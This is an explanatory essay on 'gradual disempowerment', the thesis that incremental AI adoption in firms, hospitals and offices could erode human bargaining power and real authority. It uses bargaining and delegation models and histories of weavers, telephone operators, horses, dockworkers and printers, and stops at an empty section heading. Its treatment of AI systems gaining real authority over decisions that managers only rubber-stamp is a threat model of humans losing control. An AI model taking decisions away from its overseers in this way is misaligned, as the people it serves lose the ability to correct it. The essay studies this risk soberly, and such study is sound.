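# The step-by-step replacement of people inside human–AI organisations as a path to human disempowerment

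## What people lose when a machine takes over their part of the work

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It could happen in ordinary workplaces as firms, hospitals, laboratories and public offices hand tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) systems one at a time, each for a sensible local reason, until the people who remain matter little to the result and have little say in it. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to the general thesis that incremental AI progress could remove human influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI seizing power.

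Losing power is different from losing a job. A retired factory owner still has a good deal of power, while a clerk kept on at full pay to approve whatever a program proposes has almost none. Everyone could also be fed and housed while hardly anyone is able to change the course of events.

### Substitution and complementarity

A mixed organisation is a group with a common output, such as a firm or a clinic, in which both people and AI systems do the work or make the decisions. An AI system substitutes for a person when it takes over their task, so that they add less to the result than before, and complements a person when it raises what they add. In one office, a translation program can substitute for the junior who wrote first drafts and complement the senior, who now checks five contracts a day instead of one.

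Experimenters use a stricter test of complementarity. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) requires the final decision to be right more often than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, a program reads 80 correctly, and the radiologist with the program's advice reads 77 correctly. The radiologist has improved, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls augmentation. But the pair fails the stricter test, and on accuracy alone the hospital would do better to run the program by itself. An organisation can therefore have reason to remove a person even when the machine improves that person's work.

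The presence of people beside machines does not prove that the two complement each other. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model an organisation that gives each task to whichever person or AI costs least, counting the risk of errors as a cost. Without further constraints, a single task goes wholly to the cheaper party. The two share it only if their costs tie or if some requirement, such as a minimum human share, keeps a person involved. A mixed workforce across many tasks may therefore mean only that people are still cheaper at some of them. They also distinguish four events that are easy to confuse: a technology becomes relevant to a task, a firm adopts it, a manager reassigns the task, and somebody's employment changes.

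That last change may involve no dismissals, because a firm can shrink its workforce by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If one clerk in ten leaves each year and the firm hires nobody, 100 clerks become 59 in five years. Everyone who held a post when the machine arrived may have stayed as long as they liked. The people who lose out are those the firm would have hired later, and they rarely know it.

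### Tasks, bargaining power and a say

A member of a mixed organisation can lose tasks, bargaining power (the ability to get good terms because the other side would suffer if the member left) or a say in decisions. These losses often occur together, but one can occur without the others. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, describes two manufacturers that have the same AI tools and similar workforces but give frontline workers different amounts of say. In one, supervisors receive the AI's recommendations and frontline workers receive instructions. In the other, frontline operators see the recommendations with explanations and may override them. Espinal Maya presents the contrast as a documented pattern, but the studies cited for it mostly measured productivity. A review of 120 papers in the same work found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

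Bargaining power is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Suppose one owner and one worker split equally whatever their cooperation adds to what each could make alone, and the worker alone makes 0 throughout. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) uses this splitting rule for wage talks that either side can leave at any time before production.

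| | Owner alone makes | Pair makes | Cooperation adds | Worker gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Substitute AI | 80 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Complementary AI | 20 | 200 | 180 | 90 | 110 |

With the substitute AI, the worker loses four fifths of the pay but may do exactly the same job as before, and the owner and worker together still make 100. The pay falls because the owner would now lose less if the worker left. The owner doesn't need to switch the machine on, as long as both sides know it would work.

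The split also distorts the owner's choice of machine. At equal prices the owner prefers the complementary AI, which brings the owner 110 rather than 90. If it costs 30 more and the owner pays for it before the wage talks, the owner will buy the substitute, even though the complementary machine would have left the owner and worker 70 better off together. Firms with many workers need a more elaborate model, and *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* shows that Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining game for such firms does not produce the wages they claimed. The two-party split does not depend on that result.

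The example leaves out most of what protects people outside wage talks. If the worker holds half the shares, the worker receives half of the owner's 90 as dividends. If the law reserves the work for a qualified human, the owner alone makes 0 however good the machine is, and the worker's share returns to 50. Voters can pass such a law, or tax the owner and pay the worker, even if the worker has no bargaining power left. A union also changes the calculation, because the owner must then weigh the machine against losing all the workers at once.

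### Why being hard to replace brings power

Workers differ in how much their departure would harm a firm. Bloesch, Larsen and Taska (2022), in *Which Workers Earn More at Productive Firms?*, give the example of a restaurant with one cook and one waiter, which sells nothing if either is missing. A new cook, even an experienced one, needs time to learn the recipes, but the owner can quickly train a new waiter. So when the restaurant prospers, the owner has reason to raise the cook's pay, while the waiter gets the going rate.

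Danish records fit this account. Bloesch and his co-authors found that when a worker died, the firm's profits fell most, even relative to the worker's pay, if the worker was a manager. Losses were smallest for low-wage service, administrative and manual staff. Pay followed a similar order. When a firm became permanently 10 per cent more productive, wages rose by about 1.4 per cent for managers who stayed and about 0.4 per cent for administrative, sales and low-wage service workers. The paper also notes that firms may try to reduce their dependence on particular people, for example by training workers to do each other's jobs. A program that held the recipes would have a similar effect, making the cook as easy to replace as the waiter.

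Influence inside an organisation seems to follow a similar logic. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, attributed differences in power between departments to a combination of three things: how well a department copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt the others, how central it is to their work, and how hard it is to replace. *Strategic Contingency*, a page on the management website KBManage, quotes their example of engineers who gain power by repairing breakdowns that interfere with everyone else's work. Lucas (1983), in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, illustrates the last of the three with a firm's own lawyers, who are unlikely to be powerful if outside counsel can provide the same services at an acceptable cost.

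The theory has been tested a fair amount, with mixed results. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, recalls that the team chose small breweries and packaging factories because their departments were alike and easy to understand. According to Lucas, the test covered four departments in each of seven firms. Coping with uncertainty mattered most but was not enough on its own. Immediacy (how soon the rest of the firm suffers if a department stops) came next, followed by difficulty of substitution and then the number of connections to other departments. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version of the theory among 54 administrators at five universities.

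In his own study, Lucas expected computing departments to be powerful because other departments had come to rely on their systems. But managers in 40 manufacturing plants ranked computing last of five departments in both power and influence. The managers saw computing work as routine and considered only accounting easier to replace. These were perceptions at one point in time, so they cannot establish cause and effect, but they are a reason not to assume that power goes to whoever runs the machines.

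If the theory is roughly right, an AI that forecasts breakdowns removes some of the uncertainty that gave the engineers their standing. It may also create new uncertainty about its own errors, which would raise the standing of whoever can deal with them. How much people lose depends largely on whether any bottleneck tasks remain, meaning tasks that limit total output and can't yet be automated. People who do these tasks stay valuable no matter how much of the surrounding work is automated.

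### The right to decide and control over the decision

A say in decisions can slip away while the right to decide stays exactly where it was. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate must settle on one project among several, some of them disastrous. Each can study the options at a cost. The superior becomes fully informed with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior will not choose blind, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. That is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves her. If studying costs her *g*(*E*),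 her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term represents rubber-stamping, where the manager approves the subordinate's choice without having studied the case. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the manager has studied the case and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed. If a manager has time to study one case in five and the subordinate is informed in nine cases out of ten, the subordinate in effect decides 72 cases in 100. If the manager's workload grows until she can study only one case in twenty, the subordinate in effect decides about 86 in 100, although the manager still signs all the approvals.

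This can happen without laziness or deceit, because approving is the superior's best choice given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift control to subordinates. They also find that subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects, so an organisation may benefit from the same arrangement that reduces the superior's control.

Much of the arithmetic carries over if the subordinate is an AI system that drafts the options. Its recommendations need only differ sometimes from what a well-informed manager would have chosen, even if the system has no ambitions of its own. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training limits what a commercial model will recommend,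 and that the organisation buying access cannot change that training. Some of the control that a hospital's managers lose may therefore pass to people at a software company, which is bad for the managers but not yet a loss to humanity.

### The claim as a chain

To get from a reassigned task to humanity losing control of its future takes six links:

1. Tasks move from people to machines.
2. People's bargaining power falls, because organisations can manage without them.
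3. Real authority over decisions follows.
4. Ownership, votes and law fail to make up for what people have lost.
5. All this happens across most organisations at once.
6. It cannot be reversed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a shorter sequence of the same kind: authority is transferred, human agency erodes, and people lose any realistic way to restore it. They insist that each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. They write that delegation alone does not establish that the final stage will follow, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

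Each link in the longer chain also needs its own evidence. Figures on how much work AI does show little beyond the movement of tasks; in the complementary row of the table, the worker's share goes up. Pay, and what happens when staff leave, are better guides to bargaining power. Showing that real authority has shifted requires evidence of how often people overrule the machine and whether they knew enough to do so. Workplace data reveal almost nothing about whether ownership, votes and law compensate, which is a matter of politics. Someone who gives each of the six links a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent, though people might also lose control by some other route.

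The argument depends more than it may seem to on the substitute AI spreading across organisations. Suppose a worker facing the AI could earn 40 elsewhere. Cooperation adds only 20 to what the owner makes alone, so the worker leaves and earns the 40. But if other employers have bought the same machine and the outside wage has dropped to 10, the worker stays and gets 15. Bargaining within a firm may not repair this kind of damage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a cost that each firm's automation imposes on other firms through the product market, and finds that severance deals between a firm and its own workers cannot correct it.

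Irreversibility is the hardest part of the argument to establish, because organisations do reverse their decisions. A firm that dismissed its clerks last month can probably hire them back. A firm that stopped replacing clerks who left may find after fifteen years that nobody under forty knows the work. It would then have to train new clerks while its competitors carried on using machines, which would be slow and expensive but far from impossible.

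## Looms, telephone exchanges and horses, 1800 to 1980

Power looms replaced cotton weavers, automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, and engines replaced working horses. Good records of all three replacements survive. They give dates and figures for the first two links in the chain, the movement of tasks to machines and the loss of bargaining power. They also show how long organisations can keep needing people after someone invents a machine to do the work.

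### The hand-loom weavers

Machines took over spinning cotton into yarn before they took over weaving the yarn into cloth. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Many spinners who lost their work took up weaving, which was easy to learn and which families could do at home. The spinning machines complemented the weavers, who still had to weave all the cheap yarn by hand. In the best years before 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

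Pay then fell steeply, although for a long time the trade kept growing. These are Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for Britain, with pay in old pence (240 to the pound):

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| Power looms | very few | 14,150 | 100,000 |

Between 1806 and 1820 the weavers' pay fell by almost three fifths while their number grew by nearly a third, so job counts alone would have made the trade look healthy. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's income would buy about 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By the 1830s, on most accounts, weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

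Only about 11,000 people worked at power looms in 1820, so the looms can't have caused all of the early fall by taking the weavers' work. One likely cause is that weaving was easy to take up, so newcomers crowded in. The threat of the machines may also have weakened the weavers' position before mills installed many of them, just as an owner can weaken workers' position with a substitute that is never switched on. We can't tell from the figures how much each of these two causes contributed.

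The dates are also uncertain. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, uses different evidence on earnings and dates the good years to 1793–1817. That puts more of the collapse in earnings in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading fast and are a more plausible cause. Power looms wove about 5 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1815 and about 95 per cent in 1845. On either dating, pay fell well before the jobs went, as the number of hand-loom weavers held up until the early 1830s.

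Some historians think the weavers stayed in their trade out of a stubborn attachment to independence. A weaver at home could choose when to work, whereas a mill owner set the hours and the pace, so moving into a factory meant losing that control as well as the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other jobs. No other industry was booming in Lancashire, and until the 1820s the cotton mills grew too slowly to take in many weavers. The mills also preferred to employ women at the power looms, at lower pay than hand-loom weavers had earned.

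The weavers also had too little political power to recover what they had lost in the market. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law barred workers from bargaining collectively. Weavers petitioned Parliament for help, got little, and increasingly demanded the vote. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson regard the lack of a vote and of bargaining rights as critical to why workers gained so little from early industrialisation. That is plausible, but a single episode can't show how much the vote would have helped, and new kinds of work were also spreading when conditions improved, mostly after about 1850.

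### How high pay attracted the machine

The power loom took a long time to work well. Edmund Cartwright conceived it in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand-loom weaver made 65.

A machine at half the speed could compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, its operators were women on low pay, and a separate machine for stiffening the threads, patented in 1803 and 1804, let one weaver with an assistant mind two looms. Hand-woven cloth was also expensive. Allen calculates that a standard piece cost about 300 pence when hand-loom weavers were prospering, so a power loom could break even at 33 passes a minute. Around 1770 weavers had earned only about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. If they had still earned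 so little after 1800, the cloth would have cost 245 pence and the power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even. No power loom reached that speed until shortly before 1822.

Allen concludes that without the weavers' high pay the power loom might never have appeared. A cost model can't establish that much, but the Irish linen trade supports the general point that high wages encourage mechanisation. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s, when they had almost entirely replaced hand looms in British cotton weaving, manufacturers in Ulster still used hand looms because labour was so cheap. The famine of the 1840s then reduced the workforce, wages rose, and manufacturers began to adopt power looms in the 1850s.

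This history suggests that people who do bottleneck tasks may not stay valuable. Cheap yarn made weaving a bottleneck in the 1780s, and weavers' pay rose. Being hard to replace protected them for roughly a generation, but their high pay also gave inventors a reason to build a machine that could replace weavers.

### Less labour per yard, more weavers in the mills

Weaving is also a standard example of automation that creates jobs. According to the economist James Bessen's book *Learning by Doing* (2015), machines in American cotton mills took over about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, so output per hour rose roughly fifty-fold. Yet the number of factory weavers grew, which Bessen attributes mainly to demand for cloth.

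The number of weavers that mills need depends on the labour in each yard of cloth multiplied by the yards sold. If a better loom halves the labour per yard, mills need more weavers only if they sell more than twice as much cloth. In the early nineteenth century they could, because most people owned few clothes and bought far more cloth as it became cheaper. Economists call such demand elastic. Demand became less elastic once most people had enough clothes. Further price cuts then sold little extra cloth, and American textile employment fell in the twentieth century.

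Bessen found in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008) that much of the saving in labour came from what weavers learned on the job rather than from inventions. The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), also found that mills' response to changing wages and machine prices accounted for little of the growth in output per hour. A weaver who had learned to keep several looms running was worth more to a mill than a beginner, so the power loom gradually created a valuable new skill even as it destroyed the value of an older one.

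None of this helped the hand-loom weavers of Lancashire much. Factory jobs multiplied over a century, but many went to women, younger people or workers in another country. Employment in an occupation can recover even if the people who were working in it never do. The weaving figures fit both the optimistic and the pessimistic account because the two accounts are about different people.

### Why the automatic exchange took ninety years

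In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was testing automatic switches in the early 1900s. It also had a strong motive to automate, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 telephones has about a billion. As cities grew, each call passed through more operators, and AT&T needed ever more of them. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United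 States, and operators made up over half its workforce.

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, but AT&T had also built much of the rest of its business around them. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. They helped callers who didn't know a number or couldn't get through. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T printed letters beside the digits. To remove the operators, the company had to distribute new telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, hire mechanics, and teach customers to dial. It also had to change its accounts, since money once spent on wages now went to equipment, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

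Feigenbaum and Gross capture the problem in a small model. A firm has several activities, each with a task of its own, and one shared task that enters them all, in this case connecting calls. Each activity costs 1 before any savings. A machine saves *α*/2 on the shared task and *α*/2 on the activity's own task. The activity also costs *β* less if the same method, human or mechanical, serves for both tasks, because the two then fit together. The cost of each activity is therefore:

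- 1 − *β* if people do both tasks;
- 1 − *α*/2 if a machine does only the shared task;
- 1 − *α* − *β* if machines do both.

With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.15, replacing only the operator raises the firm's running costs from 0.85 to 0.90, even though the machine is cheaper at the operator's task. Replacing everything lowers them to 0.65, but the firm must first pay to convert every activity, so it may sensibly wait until the machines improve or its market grows.

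The model fits AT&T's behaviour, but it can't show how many of the ninety years this cause explains. For much of the first thirty years, the automatic switch wasn't good enough. AT&T's early trials found no significant saving over operators and no better service, and automatic equipment didn't match human operators for speed and accuracy until the 1910s.

After 1919 the main obstacle to automatic switching was that many exchanges were small. Dial service reached 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage slowed the work, but neither lasted long enough to explain why it took another four decades. Automatic switches were useful mainly because they made large networks less complex to run. Village exchanges were already simple, so the company left most small places on manual service until the equipment improved or the town grew.

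### What happened to the operators and to the women who came after them

AT&T's regional companies converted to dial one town at a time, and similar towns switched at different dates, so the change was close to an experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) gathered conversion dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles and combined them with census records. Their main sample covers 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

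Following women who already worked as operators meant finding the same person in two censuses, which is hard because most women changed their surname on marriage. The researchers used family trees on a genealogy website to link about 27,000 operators to the census ten years later. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods, in places that did and did not switch to automatic exchanges.

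Operators whose town switched were about 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be operators ten years later, a drop of roughly a third. Those over 25 fared worse and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women of all ages who were still working, former operators in towns that switched were about 10 points more likely than those elsewhere to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 per cent less.

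These averages probably understate how much the change harmed women who had planned to make a career at the switchboard, because many operators would have left anyway. Turnover was up to 40 per cent a year, according to internal AT&T memos. At that rate, if everybody had been equally likely to leave, only about a fifth of a group would have remained after three years. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, so a company could in principle have made much of the reduction by not replacing operators who left. Some women still lost their jobs. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work elsewhere, often at lower pay after a spell of unemployment.

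Young women who reached working age after the switch fared better. The number of young operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent, which removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs among young, white, American-born women. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of this group in work. Their central estimate is that this share rose by 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The margin of error for the change in overall employment runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, so this estimate alone does not rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced.

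The growth of other occupations is better evidence. Among young women in work, the share who were telephone operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs with similar pay. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses and earn less. Average wages did not fall measurably, but the data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

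Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they converted, so cheaper calls can't explain the new jobs in the way that cheaper cloth explains the jobs of factory weavers. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not previously employed secretaries or typists. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new work for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. A doctor, for example, could now find a stenographer. But in the towns that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the conversion. The women in the study also had better access to office work than many others. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

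### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief argued that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming, where the tractor first reduced the horse's role and then ended it. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. Over the same period the number of tractors rose from about 85,000 to more than 4 million.

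The number of horses fell by about 5 per cent a year on average, and farmers could achieve much of that by breeding fewer foals. Earlier machines had increased the demand for horses. Railways brought more freight for horses to cart to and from the station, and mechanical reapers needed teams to pull them. As with the weavers, machines complemented horses for decades, until a machine could do the horses' part of the work.

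The comparison between horses and human workers is imperfect, though less so than people might hope. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines that replace them, but the hand-loom weavers' main assets were a skill and a loom, and the power loom devalued both. Workers in a modern democracy can also vote, but most weavers could not. American women could vote nationwide from 1920, just as dial service began to spread, and Congress eventually held hearings on the loss of telephone operators' jobs, but the conversions to dial continued.

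The strongest objection to Leontief's comparison is that people can retrain. A horse could do little besides pull and carry, so it had no other work once engines pulled more cheaply, whereas a young woman who could not become an operator could learn to type. This objection depends on there being work that machines can't yet do, a difficulty the economist David Ricardo came to see during the weavers' decline. In 1817, Acemoglu and Johnson report, he assured a correspondent that no machine entirely replaces human labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that he had changed his mind about machinery, and he wrote privately that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Leontief's comparison becomes more apt as machines get closer to doing all the work.

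The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that it would not have paid for their feed. People whose work no longer covers their living costs may still have savings, benefits or relatives to support them. A retired horse could live well too, but only if its owner chose to feed it, and the horse had no part in that decision. This dependence is a closer parallel to disempowerment than the loss of work is. But the history of horses can't show whether people would become dependent in the same way, because horses never had any authority to lose.

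### How quickly it happened, and to whom

Each replacement took decades, even after a commercially useful machine existed. It took about 43 years from Horrocks's patent for power looms to weave nearly all British cotton, and 59 years from AT&T's first dial exchange for the company to replace its last manual one. But the change could be sudden in any one town. Engineers spent years preparing an exchange, then moved the lines to the new equipment in a few minutes. A slow national trend is therefore a poor guide to how much warning a particular worker gets.

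Some of the causes of delay should also apply to AI. Feigenbaum and Gross expect many uses of AI to require changes throughout an organisation, as the automatic switch did. But AT&T also had to make and install dial telephones, cables and switching equipment, and software needs less new hardware in each workplace. The switch could only connect calls, while an AI system that could also write the bills and answer callers would remove part of the mismatch that kept operators in place, so the ninety-year delay is weak evidence that AI will be equally slow.

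The heaviest losses fell on people who had put years into the trade. If jobs had been cut only by not replacing people who left, the losses would have fallen on later entrants instead. Young women avoided the worst of it because other employers wanted them, and those employers could absorb them because the switch removed only about one in fifty of young women's jobs. If many occupations had disappeared at once, typing pools and restaurants would have had far more applicants and perhaps fewer vacancies, and the telephone records don't show what would have happened in that case.

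People lost tasks, pay and independence to machines in these cases, but the authority they lost went to other people. Mill owners took control of the working day from weavers, and the managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. The looms and switches did no managerial work, and could not have advised an owner on whom to hire or drafted the plan for the next conversion.

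## Bargains that protected people in post, from the docks to the trading floor

Hand-loom weavers and telephone operators had almost no control over the terms on which machines replaced them, but some later groups had considerable control. American dockworkers and New York printers bargained with employers who wanted new machines, German factory workers elected representatives whom employers had to consult, and many floor traders owned a share of the exchange where they worked. Such arrangements can protect the person in a job, the post itself (so the employer must refill it when that person leaves) or the group's say in how the work is done. Most of these groups kept their members in work while the posts disappeared.

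### The West Coast docks

Until 1960, gangs of dockworkers on the US West Coast loaded most cargo by hand, under rules that their union had won in repeated strikes. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a gang usually had eight men even where two or four could do the work, so four drank coffee and played cards while the other four loaded. For many goods, a single hoist could not exceed 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be unloaded onto the pier and put on another pallet before it went aboard.

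In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) traded away most of these rules. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association, allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and run many jobs with four men in the hold. If the two sides disagreed about how many workers a new method needed, the employer's number applied until the contract's disputes procedure settled the matter. The union kept the right to challenge unsafe work and excessive loads on individual workers.

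In return, employers agreed to pay $29 million into a fund over about five and a half years. The fund would top up weekly pay if machines reduced the available hours, and it financed early retirement. The settlement ruled out layoffs caused by automation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). But the fund's guarantees covered only "present fully registered" workers, "minus attrition".

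Carlsson estimates that the industry had saved about $200 million by 1966, roughly seven times what the employers paid in. More than a third of the union's voters opposed the 1960 deal, and younger men were especially critical. The people who would have held the jobs 20 years later had no vote. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money, conditions" inherited from an earlier one.

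The bargain worked well for the men already registered. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) gives figures from a history by Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director at the time. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered men fell by 10 per cent, from 16,002 to 14,381, while an index of productivity more than doubled. According to Fairley, employers had laid nobody off by the late 1970s. On the East and Gulf coasts, where a different union resisted the machines for longer, the number of dockworkers fell by 35 per cent between 1960 and 1970.

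That comparison probably makes the agreement look more effective than it was, because trade with Asia was growing fast, and this growth probably did more than the pay guarantee to keep the men in work. Business was so good that in 1966 the fund still held $13 million, and the union shared most of it out as bonuses.

Containers were a harder test because factories and inland depots could now pack goods into steel boxes, which cranes moved between lorry and ship, so much of the dockworkers' work left the docks. *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin from 1974, describes the 134-day strike that followed in 1971 and 1972. The union won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers and 18 hours' pay for a junior class, with a ceiling on the total cost. In 1973 employers promised not to shrink the registered workforce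 except by attrition. The 1972 contract covered about 15,000 workers and the 1973 contract about 13,000.

The union did less well at keeping the work itself. It wanted its members to pack containers near the ports, and employers agreed to pay a tax of a dollar a ton on containers that other workers had packed. Within months, federal judges struck down both the tax and the union's claim to the packing. Employers also wanted to choose their own regular crane drivers instead of taking whoever was next at the union's hiring hall, as they traditionally had. An arbitrator let them choose for up to 22 days a month.

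The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, could no longer refuse machines, but it kept some say over them. In 1963 it complained that employers were piling on heavier loads without buying equipment, and it demanded more machinery. In 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches, which made the work easier.

A similar trade followed in 2002, when West Coast employers won the right to computerise clerical work. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reported that at least 400 clerks would lose their positions, but every unionised dockworker would have a job until retirement. The workforce has since grown by 50 per cent, to nearly 16,000 registered workers, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *2025 PMA Annual Report* (2025). In the report, the employers credit technology with supporting higher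 cargo volumes. They have an interest in defending the technology, and cargo might have grown without it. Still, the job guarantee, though written for a shrinking trade, did not prevent employers from hiring again when they needed people.

### New York's printers

Newspaper printers in New York first tried to keep automated typesetting out. Most of them worked with the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line of text in molten lead, and by the early 1960s computers could drive faster equipment with fewer people. Sherman (2012), in *The Long Goodbye*, describes how a strike over pay, contract dates and automation shut the city's seven main papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963, and helped to put four of them out of business. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, contrasts the printers' long campaign with the cautious acceptance of automation by the broad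 industrial unions of the period. Those unions had members in many occupations and could survive losing one, but the printers' local represented a single occupation.

By 1974 the printers' position was much weaker. When they struck the *Daily News* in May, the paper was able to print two million copies a day without them, according to History of Information. Yet two months later they won a deal that guaranteed 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times*, jobs for life. In exchange, the *Times* and the *Daily News* could automate as they liked, according to Dunlap (2016), in *The Last Hot-Type Printer Puts Down His Tools*. The vote was 1,009 to 41 in favour, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*.

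Publishers promised printers lifetime jobs even though they had just managed without them, partly because the union's contract had obstructed computers for a decade and its consent was worth paying for. The promise also got cheaper every year because it covered a fixed list of people. If a publisher no longer needs any of its 100 printers, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, it pays 100 unneeded wages in the first year, 35 in the eleventh and very few after thirty years. In total, the guarantee costs as much as keeping all 100 for ten years, while the saving from the machines continues indefinitely. A promise to keep 100 posts filled would cost 100 wages every year for as long as it lasted.

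Many of the printers were also nearing retirement. Sherman describes most of the 1962 strikers as men in their forties, so by 1974 most would have been in their fifties. Publishers could also pay printers to leave sooner. At the *Washington Post*, whose printers won a lifetime guarantee in 1974, about a fifth took a payment to leave at once, and the paper repeated the offer every two or three years, according to a history published by the postal workers' union APWU (2003).

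The *Times* set its last page on Linotypes in July 1978. Rudolph Stocker, the last *Times* printer with a lifetime job guarantee, had started there as an apprentice in 1965. He learned to lay out advertisements on a computer and stayed until May 2016. The trade had ended in 42 years, though nobody had dismissed the printers.

The printers lost their say much sooner. In History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, an interview from 1981, the *Daily News* printer Helen Zalph recalls that printers used to chase anyone else off the floor for touching a piece of hot metal. They still formally had exclusive rights to some of the work, but reporters now had terminals connected to the same computer, and the printers could not see when a reporter corrected a proof. The number of printers in her composing room had fallen by half since the new system arrived, and she accepted that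 the paper did not need more. The printers had kept a formal right but lost the information they needed to use it, like the manager who signs approvals without studying them.

In *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the historian Joshua Freeman finds much the same among five groups of New York workers, including dockworkers, garment workers and electricians. Their unions had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations.

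### Robots in German factories

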